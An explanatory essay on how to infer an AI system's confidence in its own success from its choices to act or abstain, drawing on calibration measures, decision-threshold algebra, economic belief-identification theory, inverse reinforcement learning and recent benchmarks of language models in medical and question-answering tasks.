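# Inferring an AI system's confidence in itself from its choices

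## Confidence, capability and choice

Researchers can study how well an AI system judges its own chances of success by asking it and by observing what it chooses to do. Choices are informative because a system can usually decline to answer or pass the task to a human, and it has a reason to do so if it expects to fail. Economists call the general method of inferring what an agent wants or believes from its choices "revealed preference".

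A medical agent, an AI system that questions patients and proposes diagnoses, might name a disease without asking the patient a single follow-up question. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give two possible explanations. The agent may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may see each question as a burden on the patient and skip questions it would otherwise find useful. A developer needs to know which, because the remedies differ. An overconfident agent needs a better estimate of how often its early diagnoses are right. An agent that overrates the burden of questions needs to learn that patients would rather answer a few than receive the wrong treatment. Telling the overconfident agent that questions are welcome might change very little, because it already expects to learn almost nothing from them.

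Current models behave like this agent. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. The models received each item of clinical data only if they requested it before committing to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last, where several models asked for one or two items and then answered. Models that obtained more of the data also scored higher (the correlation was 0.69). This looks like overconfidence, but the benchmark also cancelled a case after too many wrong requests, so requesting more data carried a risk.

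*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) infers a system's confidence directly from its behaviour. The paper calls the system "overconfident" in the cases of 51 patients, in 42 of them because it acted without gathering information. In one case, the system recommended withholding a drug for a serious condition when it should have sought a specialist's advice. But the paper also suggests that such systems need an option to request more information, rather than being constrained to make recommendations from incomplete data. If the system had no way to ask, its failure to ask is weak evidence of how confident it was.

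### Capability, confidence and how to compare them

Capability is how often a system succeeds at a given kind of task, with given tools, a given budget and a given number of attempts. A system that usually fails on one attempt may usually succeed within five. Capability can also be measured on a single question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, did this by sampling many answers to the same question and taking the fraction that were correct.

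Stated confidence is the probability of success that the system reports when asked. Implied confidence is the probability of success that would make the system's choices sensible under an assumed objective and decision rule. A decision rule is the way an agent turns beliefs and values into a choice, including its habits and random errors. An observer calculates implied confidence from the system's behavior. The result does not imply that the system feels certain, and it changes if the observer assumes a different objective.

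Either sort of confidence can agree with capability in two ways. Calibration is agreement in level, so a calibrated system succeeds at 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%, for example. Discrimination is agreement in order, which means the system is more confident about the tasks it will succeed at than about those it will fail. A system can be good at one and bad at the other, as in this invented record of ten tasks.

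| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (%) | 99 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 79 |
| Outcome | success | success | success | failure | success | failure | failure | failure | failure | failure |

The system's average stated confidence is 90% and its success rate is 40%, so it is overconfident by 50 percentage points, but it orders the tasks almost perfectly. Ordering is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs, and the success received higher confidence in 23 of them (the exception is task 5 against task 4), which gives an AUROC of 0.96. Random ordering would score 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering would score 1. Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as "indifferent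 to calibration". If the system halved every confidence in the table, the AUROC would stay at 0.96 while the average confidence fell to 45%, close to the true success rate. If it reported 40% for all ten tasks, its average confidence would match its success rate exactly, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence would be useless for deciding which tasks to attempt.

Two other measures are common in the literature. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The system in the table has a Brier score of about 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have had if it had reported 50% every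 time.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that psychologists have called overconfidence. Overestimation is rating one's performance, ability or chance of success too highly, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly against other people, like a student who thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class did better. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, people asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, give ranges that are too narrow and contain the right answer less than half the time.

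These errors tend not to occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy explain this pattern without appealing to vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a prior expectation of their score and an imperfect impression of how it went, and a reasonable estimate falls between the two. Suppose a student expected to score 5 out of 10 but has the impression that she scored 9. If she gives the two equal weight, she will estimate 7. If her impression was right, she has underestimated herself, and after a hard quiz the same reasoning would have led her to overestimate. A study could therefore find underconfidence as well as overconfidence, and neither by itself shows that the reasoning is faulty.

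The decision to attempt a task depends mainly on overestimation, so from here on overconfidence means confidence, stated or implied, above the actual rate of success. This definition cannot entirely exclude overprecision, because most studies of overestimation ask for confidence one question at a time, and someone who is too sure that a particular answer is right is both overestimating their performance and being overprecise. Moore and Healy therefore also asked people to estimate their score over a whole set of questions. Moore has since compared people and language models on all three errors by having them guess other people's survey responses. The Social Science Prediction Platform's listing for the study, *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, is open for forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026 and gives no results.

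### The threshold for acting

How sure a system should be before it acts depends on what the possible outcomes are worth. Let a correct action be worth b, let a wrong one cost c, and let deferring be worth d, where deferring means giving no answer or passing the task to another agent or to a human. If the action succeeds with probability p, it gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. Acting is better than deferring when

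pb − (1 − p)c > d.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + c) > c + d, and so, provided that b + c is positive,

p > (c + d)/(b + c).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. In a quiz where a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and no answer scores zero, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 0, so the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. In an office, success may score zero because everyone expects it, while a mistake loses four points and calling in a human loses one. Then b = 0, c = 4 and d = −1, so the threshold is (4 − 1)/(0 + 4), or 0.75.

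If the system in the table took the quiz and acted on its stated confidence, it would answer the nine questions it rates above 80%, get four right and five wrong, and score −16 points. Answering none would score 0. But its confidence orders the questions well enough that it would earn three points and make no mistakes if it answered only those it rates above 94%. An engineer could find a cutoff like this from a record of past results, so discrimination is valuable even in a badly calibrated system.

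The formula can also illustrate the two explanations of the medical agent's behavior, if asking the patient another question counts as a form of deferring. With b = 1 and c = 4 as before, and a net value of d = 0.5 for asking, the threshold for diagnosing at once is 4.5/5, or 0.90. An agent whose early diagnoses are right 70% of the time, but which believes they are right 95% of the time, will not ask. An agent that correctly puts its chances at 85% will not ask either if it subtracts another 0.5 for the burden on the patient, because d then falls to 0 and the threshold to 0.80.

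The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer confidence from a choice. A system that acts when the threshold is 0.80 has an implied confidence of at least 0.80, if it values the outcomes as the observer assumes. One choice gives only a bound, and developers rarely give models the values as numbers. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, or b > d > −c in the symbols used here. This ordering guarantees a threshold between 0 and 1 but does not determine where it lies. OpenAI also asks models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. It advises them typically to attempt the task unless the consequences would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. A model that follows this advice will often proceed without asking,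 for reasons that have little to do with how sure it is.

Stakes alone can change what a system does while its confidence stays the same. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on health questions that lacked necessary context. When nothing in the question suggested danger, the models answered inappropriately in 73% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When the question was urgent, the range was 5% to 36%. They conclude that the models are "not uniformly overconfident" and that they react to explicit signs of risk while overlooking missing context. A higher threshold for answering urgent questions would also fit these figures. With b = 1 and d = 0, raising c from 4 to 19 raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, so a system that is 90% sure would answer the harmless question but not the urgent one. A trained reaction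 to alarming words could also explain the pattern.

Results from a benchmark of staged diagnosis are even harder to explain by confidence alone. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models the findings of 1,050 medical cases one at a time, and after each finding the model either waited or chose among ten diagnoses. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, chose before the evidence was sufficient in 99.1% of cases and was right in 10.9% of those it answered, about the rate expected from random guessing. The task gave little reason for haste, since waiting carried no penalty unless the findings ran out before the model answered. Larger models often made the opposite error and kept waiting when the evidence was already sufficient, as judged unanimously by three other language models. In the runs that reached that point, the nine models gave the correct diagnosis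 an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. Whether they should have answered depends on the confidence required to answer, since a model at 0.75 is right to wait if the threshold is 0.80 but not if it is 0.50. A threshold cannot explain all the choices, however, because rearranging the early findings changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons, and outcomes often differed even where both orders had left the model with nearly the same probabilities.

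### Why a reported number is not enough

Asking a system how sure it is would be simpler than inferring its confidence from its choices, but a language model will produce a plausible probability on request whether or not any such quantity played a part in its decision. Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that the number is just more text, disconnected from anything else the model does, and note that training on human preferences may distort it. This fault is separate from poor calibration, since a mistaken estimate can still guide decisions, as when a doctor acts on one in good faith. Comparing a model's reports with its success rate would not expose the fault, because the model can report an accurate estimate that has no bearing on its actions. Yamin and colleagues therefore devised a formal test of reports against decisions.

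A second reason to distrust reported confidence is that it can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts whether the model is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, each model saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, confidence on a labelled scale separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for probabilities taken from the models' output distribution. Yet the labelled ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 AUROC, and numerical ratings did so by 0.20. On one set of questions, a model rated its confidence at 100 more than 98% of the time.

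Kumaran removed from the model's confidence ratings whatever they shared with its output probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it predicted correctness at only near chance. This counts against the explanation that the rating is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever the rating is low. On this evidence, a stated confidence of 90% is a better guide to whether the model will answer rather than abstain than to whether the answer is right.

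A model's stated confidence can therefore help predict its choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for output probabilities, although it predicted correctness less well than those probabilities did. This does not establish that stated confidence influenced the decision to abstain, since both could come from the same internal state. How closely stated confidence relates to behavior has to be determined separately for each model, and only from a record of its choices.

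Choices can also mislead. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, put 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous, to ten models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations or older. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. But they nearly always answered when that was the task, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. A model that answers directly may therefore still have registered the ambiguity. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, and counting how often a model asks for clarification would not distinguish such a habit from a failure to notice.

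## Why choices alone do not separate confidence from objectives

Suppose a system succeeds at 60% of jobs of a certain kind, and it accepts one that gives it 1 point for success and takes away 3 for failure. Declining would have given it 0 points. By the threshold formula, with b = 1, c = 3 and d = 0, accepting makes sense only if the system's confidence exceeds 75%. Its success rate is 60%, so it seems to be overconfident by at least 15 percentage points.

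This conclusion assumes that the system counts losses in full. If it counts them at only 0.4 of their actual size, a loss of 3 counts as 1.2 and the threshold falls to 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. A calibrated system, which puts its chances at exactly 0.60, would then accept the job too. Its owner would still lose 0.6 per job on average, but a better estimate would not prevent that.

### Trading beliefs against utilities

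Economists met this problem in the theory of subjective expected utility. In this theory, an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, and chooses the option with the highest total. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its classic form in 1954, inferred an agent's probabilities from the bets it accepts. But some other set of probabilities, combined with different values, always explains the same bets.

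The algebra is short when there are only two possibilities, success and failure. Let q be the system's confidence, and let an option be worth x to it if it is going to succeed and y if it is going to fail. The option's expected value is

qx + (1 − q)y.

Now pick any other confidence r between 0 and 1. Multiply everything the system could receive in the case of success by q/r, and everything it could receive in the case of failure by (1 − q)/(1 − r). An agent with confidence r and these new values calculates

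r(q/r)x + (1 − r)[(1 − q)/(1 − r)]y = qx + (1 − q)y.

Every option has the same expected value as before, so the two agents make the same choices whatever jobs an observer offers them.

For example, a system with a confidence of 15/19, about 0.79, that counts payoffs at face value has an expected gain from the job of 15/19 − 3 × 4/19, or 3/19. A system with a confidence of 0.60 has the same expected gain if it multiplies the values under success by 25/19 and those under failure by 10/19, since 0.6 × 25/19 − 0.4 × 30/19 is also 3/19. This second system counts payoffs under failure 10/25, or 0.4, times as much as payoffs under success. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish the overconfident system from the calibrated system that discounts failure.

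The result holds for any finite number of possibilities, provided that both beliefs give every possibility a probability above zero ("full support") (Tsakas, 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*). Savage avoided the problem by assuming state-independent utility, meaning that a payoff is worth the same to the agent whichever possibility comes true. This singles out one belief, but we cannot confirm the assumption from choices alone. The economist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in a letter to Savage, who replied that it was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

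The error can be large. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from that correspondence in which a man is paralysed and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovering. But she values money 81 times as much if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together.

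Paying her for an accurate forecast would not help. Economists often do this with scoring rules, which pay more the closer a reported probability is to what happens. Under a standard scoring rule, reporting 90% would earn the wife the most by her own values. More generally, two agents with the same preferences and different beliefs will choose the same report under any such scheme, so at least one of them will misreport. A developer who rewards a model for accurate confidence reports faces the same objection if success matters to the model for some other reason.

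Every matching pair of beliefs and values predicts the same choices, so a developer who only wants to predict which jobs a system will accept, under payoffs of the same kind, can ignore the problem. Some theorists have replied that the problem doesn't matter at all, for the same reason, but it does matter to a developer who wants to correct the system, or to a user who treats its confidence as information about the job. Similarly, an employer who will renew the husband's contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80% would be badly misled by inferring that chance from his wife's insurance.

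### Bias, weight and habit

A system may also accept jobs because its training left it with a habit of accepting. All three explanations fit into one formula if it uses log-odds in place of probabilities. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and positive above that.

Let p be the system's actual success rate and q its confidence, and let B be the bias in its confidence, so that logit(q) = logit(p) + B. A positive B is overconfidence and a negative B is underconfidence. Let "gain" be what success brings compared with declining, let "loss" be what failure costs compared with declining, and let w be the weight the system puts on failure. A system without habits accepts when

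q × gain > (1 − q) × w × loss,

and taking logarithms turns this into logit(q) > log(loss/gain) + log(w). If a habit of accepting lowers the bar by h, the system accepts when

logit(p) > log(loss/gain) + log(w) − B − h.

In the example, logit(0.6) is 0.41 and log(3) is 1.10. Bias, weight and habit must together make up the difference of 0.69, and they can do so in many ways. The four systems below are invented to illustrate this. Each succeeds at 60% of these jobs.

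| System | Confidence | B | w | h | Lowest known chance it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Discounts failure | 0.60 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Accepts by habit | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Underconfident, but discounts failure and accepts by habit | 0.50 | −0.41 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

All four accept the job. If an observer gradually raises the loss from failure, all four begin to decline when it reaches 3.75. The observer learns that B + h − log(w) is 0.92 but not the value of each term, because changing the stakes changes only log(loss/gain). One of the four is underconfident, so the observer cannot even tell the direction of the bias from their choices.

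An observer can get around this problem by varying only the stakes. Suppose the payoff is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A system without habits will prefer a guaranteed payoff to the job when that payoff exceeds q, so the observer can infer its confidence from the point at which it switches. But this works only if the guaranteed payoff is worth as much to a system that would have failed as to one that would have succeeded, which is Savage's assumption again. That assumption may be reasonable when the payoffs are points in a game, but less so when the system has been trained to care about finishing the job.

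For the last column of the table, each system is offered a gamble that wins 1 or loses 3, with a chance of winning that an outsider has set and announced. The system's confidence in its own ability does not affect this choice, so B drops out, and the system accepts when the logit of the known chance exceeds log(loss/gain) + log(w) − h. The observer then compares the known chance at which each system starts accepting the gamble with the success rate at which it starts accepting its own jobs. All four systems accept their own jobs when their success rate is above 0.55. The overconfident one accepts the gamble only when the known chance is at least 0.75, and the gap between logit(0.75) and logit(0.55) is its bias, 0.92. The two calibrated systems have the same threshold for the gamble as for their own jobs, while the underconfident one accepts the gamble at a lower chance of winning than it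 requires on its own jobs. The observer still cannot tell habit from discounting, but does not need to if the aim is only to find B. The comparison does require w and h to be the same in both choices.

### What economists add to choices

Most of the economists' solutions also introduce something that changes the agent's beliefs in a controlled way. In 1983, Edi Karni and colleagues considered preferences between bets under probabilities that the analyst supplies, as with the gamble above. Jacques Drèze considered agents who can influence the outcome. In 2019, Jay Lu proposed giving agents new information and observing how their choices change, although this may take a lot of data. Karni also proposed, in 1999, raising the payments so high that they outweigh any other stake in the outcome, which is ruinously expensive unless the payments are hypothetical.

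*Belief identification by proxy* describes a less demanding method. The analyst asks the wife about something connected to her husband's recovery in which she has no separate stake, rather than about the recovery itself. Suppose he has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took. Her bets on which he took, placed separately for the case where he recovers and the case where he does not, therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he took the drug in each case. From these two probabilities and the 50% chance, the analyst can calculate her belief about his recovery.

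The same calculation works for the system and its job. Suppose that a reviewer secretly corrects the work on half of all jobs, chosen at random, and that the system knows this. When the system bets on whether the reviewer stepped in, it gives a 60% chance for jobs that succeeded and 20% for jobs that failed. These figures average to the overall 50% only if it expects 75% of jobs to succeed. Of those successes, 40% had no reviewer, so unreviewed successes make up 30% of all jobs. Half of all jobs have no reviewer, so the system's confidence when working alone is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60.

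The method replaces one assumption with another that is easier to defend but can still be false. If the system wants credit for its successes, it has a stake in whether the reviewer helped, so its bets no longer reliably show what it believes. The method also requires the system to give coherent conditional probabilities, which is demanding when even its single probabilities are in doubt.

Often, knowing the direction of the error would be enough. For example, people tend to say that they drive better than average, and an insurer would like to know whether they believe it, since believers may take more risks. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, proposes first asking for a probability under a scoring rule that rewards accuracy with a better chance of winning a prize, and then offering a choice between two coin tosses. For the job, the first toss would give the system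 either both the prize and the reviewer's help or neither, and the second would give it exactly one of them. A system that prefers the first toss values the prize more when it succeeds than when it fails, so its earlier report exaggerated its chance of success. If it prefers the second toss, its report was too low.

### When the decision rule is unknown

The economists' solutions assume that the agent weighs values by probabilities. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which can be any procedure that turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the agent's biases and false beliefs, which would include misplaced confidence.

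Even an observer who could predict the agent's every action could not separate its confidence from its objectives. For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behavior. A system that accepts too many jobs might want to succeed and overrate its chances, have no aims and a planner that accepts jobs anyway, or want to fail and be bad at getting what it wants. Observing it in more situations does not help, because each of these explanations can be extended to fit whatever it does next.

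When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Any such program also generates the behavior, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The absurd accounts come close to this minimum because each needs only the program for the behavior plus a few lines of code. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward turns an account of an agent that pursues success into an account of one that pursues failure incompetently. This adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity offers almost no basis for choosing between the two accounts.

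They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. The support for this conjecture is weaker. A sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest program that produces the behavior, if it describes how the behavior comes about. The argument from reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture.

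Armstrong and Mindermann hope that "some minimal assumptions" about the planner and the reward will allow the rest to be inferred from enough data. They point out that people constantly judge each other's aims and errors and often agree. Assuming that the system prefers success to failure is modest and rules out the agent that wants to fail, but all four systems in the table satisfy this assumption. To estimate B, an observer needs to know how much worse failure is for the system than the payoffs suggest, and how habit affects its choices.

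One alternative is to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network planner. It could recover rewards better than a method that assumed the wrong bias, but the approximations needed to make the planner learnable hurt performance far more than learning the bias helped. They recommend a middle ground between learning everything and assuming specific biases.

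### Inferring mistaken beliefs when the rewards are known

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, states that an observer who knows both an agent's behavior and its irrationality can deduce its preferences. Someone studying confidence can instead fix the preferences and the decision rule and try to deduce the belief.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's rewards from their actions and usually assumes that they understand how the world works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead gave people computer game tasks with known rewards and inferred from their play what they believed their actions would do. A system's confidence that it will complete a job is also a belief about what its actions will do.

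Their method assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, which depends on what the person expects to happen next. The algorithm searches for the expectations that make the observed actions most likely. For a one-step job, the log-odds of accepting equal the expected gain, which is q − 3(1 − q), or 4q − 3. A system that accepts such jobs 55% of the time has log-odds of 0.20, which gives a confidence q of 0.80. Different assumptions give a different confidence from the same record. If the system counts a failure as only 0.4 of its stated loss, its confidence is 0.64. If it takes the payoffs at face value but chooses twice as randomly as assumed, its confidence is 0.85.

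Even when the rewards are known, one task is too few to infer a player's beliefs. If a player only ever flies to one target, the belief that all actions lead straight there would explain everything the player does. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, so that a single set of beliefs had to account for behavior in all of them. In simulations, where the player's actual beliefs were known, accuracy rose with the number of tasks. They also tried favoring beliefs close to the truth, which helped when the player's beliefs were close to it. They note that the method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that this is usually too difficult. Another algorithm, which inferred rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

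Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Software then used this inference to work out where each player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

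The improvement suggests that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone who understood the game's speed perfectly but reacted too slowly might play much like someone who held those beliefs. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may similarly know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) presents a more general framework, in which the investigator chooses which features of an agent to fix as a standard and estimates the others. An investigator who is sure what a doctor ought to value can fix those values and estimate how optimistic the doctor's beliefs appear to be, or how far the doctor departs from a customary course of action. Jarrett and colleagues accept that some assumptions are unavoidable, but argue that they can be much weaker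 than assuming a perfectly rational agent.

Jarrett and colleagues' measure of optimism starts from a neutral belief and shifts it towards possibilities in which the agent does better, and the shift grows with the difference in payoff. In a simplified version for the job, the neutral odds of success are 1.5, and an optimism of 0.23 multiplies them by e^(4 × 0.23), or about 2.5, because success is worth 4 more than failure. This gives a confidence of 0.79, the same as that of the overconfident system in the table. If both payoffs doubled, the same optimism would give a confidence of 0.90, whereas the earlier formula would leave it at 0.79. The choice of model therefore affects predictions about new situations. Jarrett and colleagues describe their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behavior and make no claim about what happens in a doctor's head. Implied confidence is likewise an interpretation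 of an AI system's choices, and makes no claim about what happens inside the system.

A known bias can even help reveal preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent avoids a hole whatever it prefers, but an optimistic agent reveals its preference by taking the risk and heading for the larger reward. When the bias is unknown, several explanations may fit the same choices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences, false beliefs and biases jointly, and found that a few actions were often not enough to identify a single set of preferences. Their method assigns a probability to each explanation instead of choosing one, and a study of implied confidence could do the same.

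### Data that narrow the possibilities

Varying the stakes is the easiest addition, and it is more informative if the observer makes an assumption about habit. The formula with B, w and h treats habit as a fixed change in the odds the system requires, so changing the stakes cannot reveal it. In the model of Jarrett and colleagues, habit is a starting tendency that matters less relative to the expected gain as the stakes rise. If the log-odds of accepting are the expected gain plus any habit, then with payoffs of 1 and 3 the overconfident system accepts 54% of the time, the one that discounts failure 53%, and the habitual one 58%. When both payoffs are ten times larger, the figures become 83%, 77% and under 1%. The habitual system is now easy to identify, but the other two still behave similarly.

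The choice of which decisions to observe also matters. Laidlaw and Russell show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that an agent's trade-off between two kinds of error is easier to identify when its decisions are more uncertain, even if the agent does not decide optimally. A system that is nearly sure of success will accept the job under almost any weight on failure, so its choice reveals little about that weight.

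A reference accuracy, a known probability of being right supplied from outside, can remove both weight and habit, and research on escalation to humans uses one. But the choice to accept work and the choice to accept a gamble may differ in more than the probability. If training has given a system a habit of accepting work but not gambles, h will be 0.92 in one choice and 0 in the other, and the observer will mistake the difference for overconfidence. The system may also disbelieve the stated probability, or give more weight to a failure of its own work than to a lost bet.

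If a system acted on the confidence it reports, those reports would help separate its confidence from its objectives. A system that reports 60% confidence and keeps accepting until the penalty for failure reaches 3.75 would then have to be discounting failure, accepting by habit, or both. But the reported confidence may not have affected the decision, so some tests compare reports with actions without assuming any particular utility function.

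The most direct evidence would come from changing the system's internal state. If researchers find a signal inside a model that seems to represent its confidence, they can raise or lower it, keep the job and the payoffs the same, and see whether the model accepts more or fewer jobs. A change would show that the signal affects the choice, but not that it represents confidence, because an intervention that made the model give less weight to failure, or made it more likely to accept anything, would have the same effect. A gamble with a known chance could help here too, because changing the model's confidence in itself should affect which jobs it accepts but not how it responds to the gamble.

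## Answering or abstaining when the penalty for error changes

A researcher can find out how sure a system is of its answers by varying the penalty for wrong ones. The researcher announces the scoring rule and asks a question, which the system either answers or declines to answer. The researcher then repeats the question in fresh conversations, raising the penalty each time, until the system abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of this kind on 11 models. In one version of the prompt, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 100, and the models were asked for the answer that would maximize the expected reward.

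If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses λ points, a system maximizing its expected score should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Changing λ therefore tests a different level of confidence.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A system that answers at a penalty of 3 and abstains at 9 has an implied confidence between 0.75 and 0.90, if it has adopted the announced payoffs. Over many questions, these bounds give a rough distribution of its confidence. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions when the penalty is 1, keeps answering 50 of them when it is 3, and keeps answering 20 when it is 9. Its implied confidence is below 0.50 on 20 questions, between 0.50 and 0.75 on 30, between 0.75 and 0.90 on 30, and above 0.90 on 20. Its average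 confidence is therefore between about 0.56 and 0.80. If the system gets 40 questions right when it has to answer all of them, it is overconfident by at least 15 percentage points.

A cruder check needs only one penalty. At a penalty of 3, a calibrated system that answers only when it is more than 75% sure will be right on more than 75% of the questions it answers, so its total score will be positive. If the total is clearly negative, the system would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, and its implied confidence is too high.

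Sometimes there is no switching point. A system that answers every question at a penalty of 100 must be at least 99% sure of every answer, if it has adopted the payoffs. But it may be ignoring the penalty, and then we can't infer its confidence from its answers. A fixed habit of answering, like the h in the earlier formula, would only raise the penalty at which the system switches. A system that is 50% sure would need an h of ln(100), or about 4.6, to keep answering at a penalty of 100. That is five times the h in the earlier example.

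### RiskEval

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) named this test RiskEval and ran it on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The questions came from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems that most of these models nearly always solve. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100. At each penalty, the models faced all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from each of the other two benchmarks, and they had to state their confidence along with any answer.

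As the penalty rose, models kept answering nearly every question, even when, given their stated confidence, they should have abstained on many. Their average stated confidence also hardly changed. The table gives results for five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Wang and colleagues divide each score by 1 + λ so that scores under different penalties can be compared. On this scale, always abstaining scores 0 and always being wrong scores close to −1. The last column gives the score each model would have had if it had answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold.

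| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its stated confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

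Following their stated confidence would have raised the ten models' scores by between 0.31 and 0.69 each, but all would still have scored below zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions fit its stated confidence most often, mostly because it answered almost everything and often claimed to be nearly certain. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 68%, but only 0.5% of its decisions at these penalties fit its stated confidence. Abstaining would have helped little on GSM8K, where answering was usually right. GPT-5-nano would have scored slightly lower there if it had followed its stated confidence, because its average of 81% was too low.

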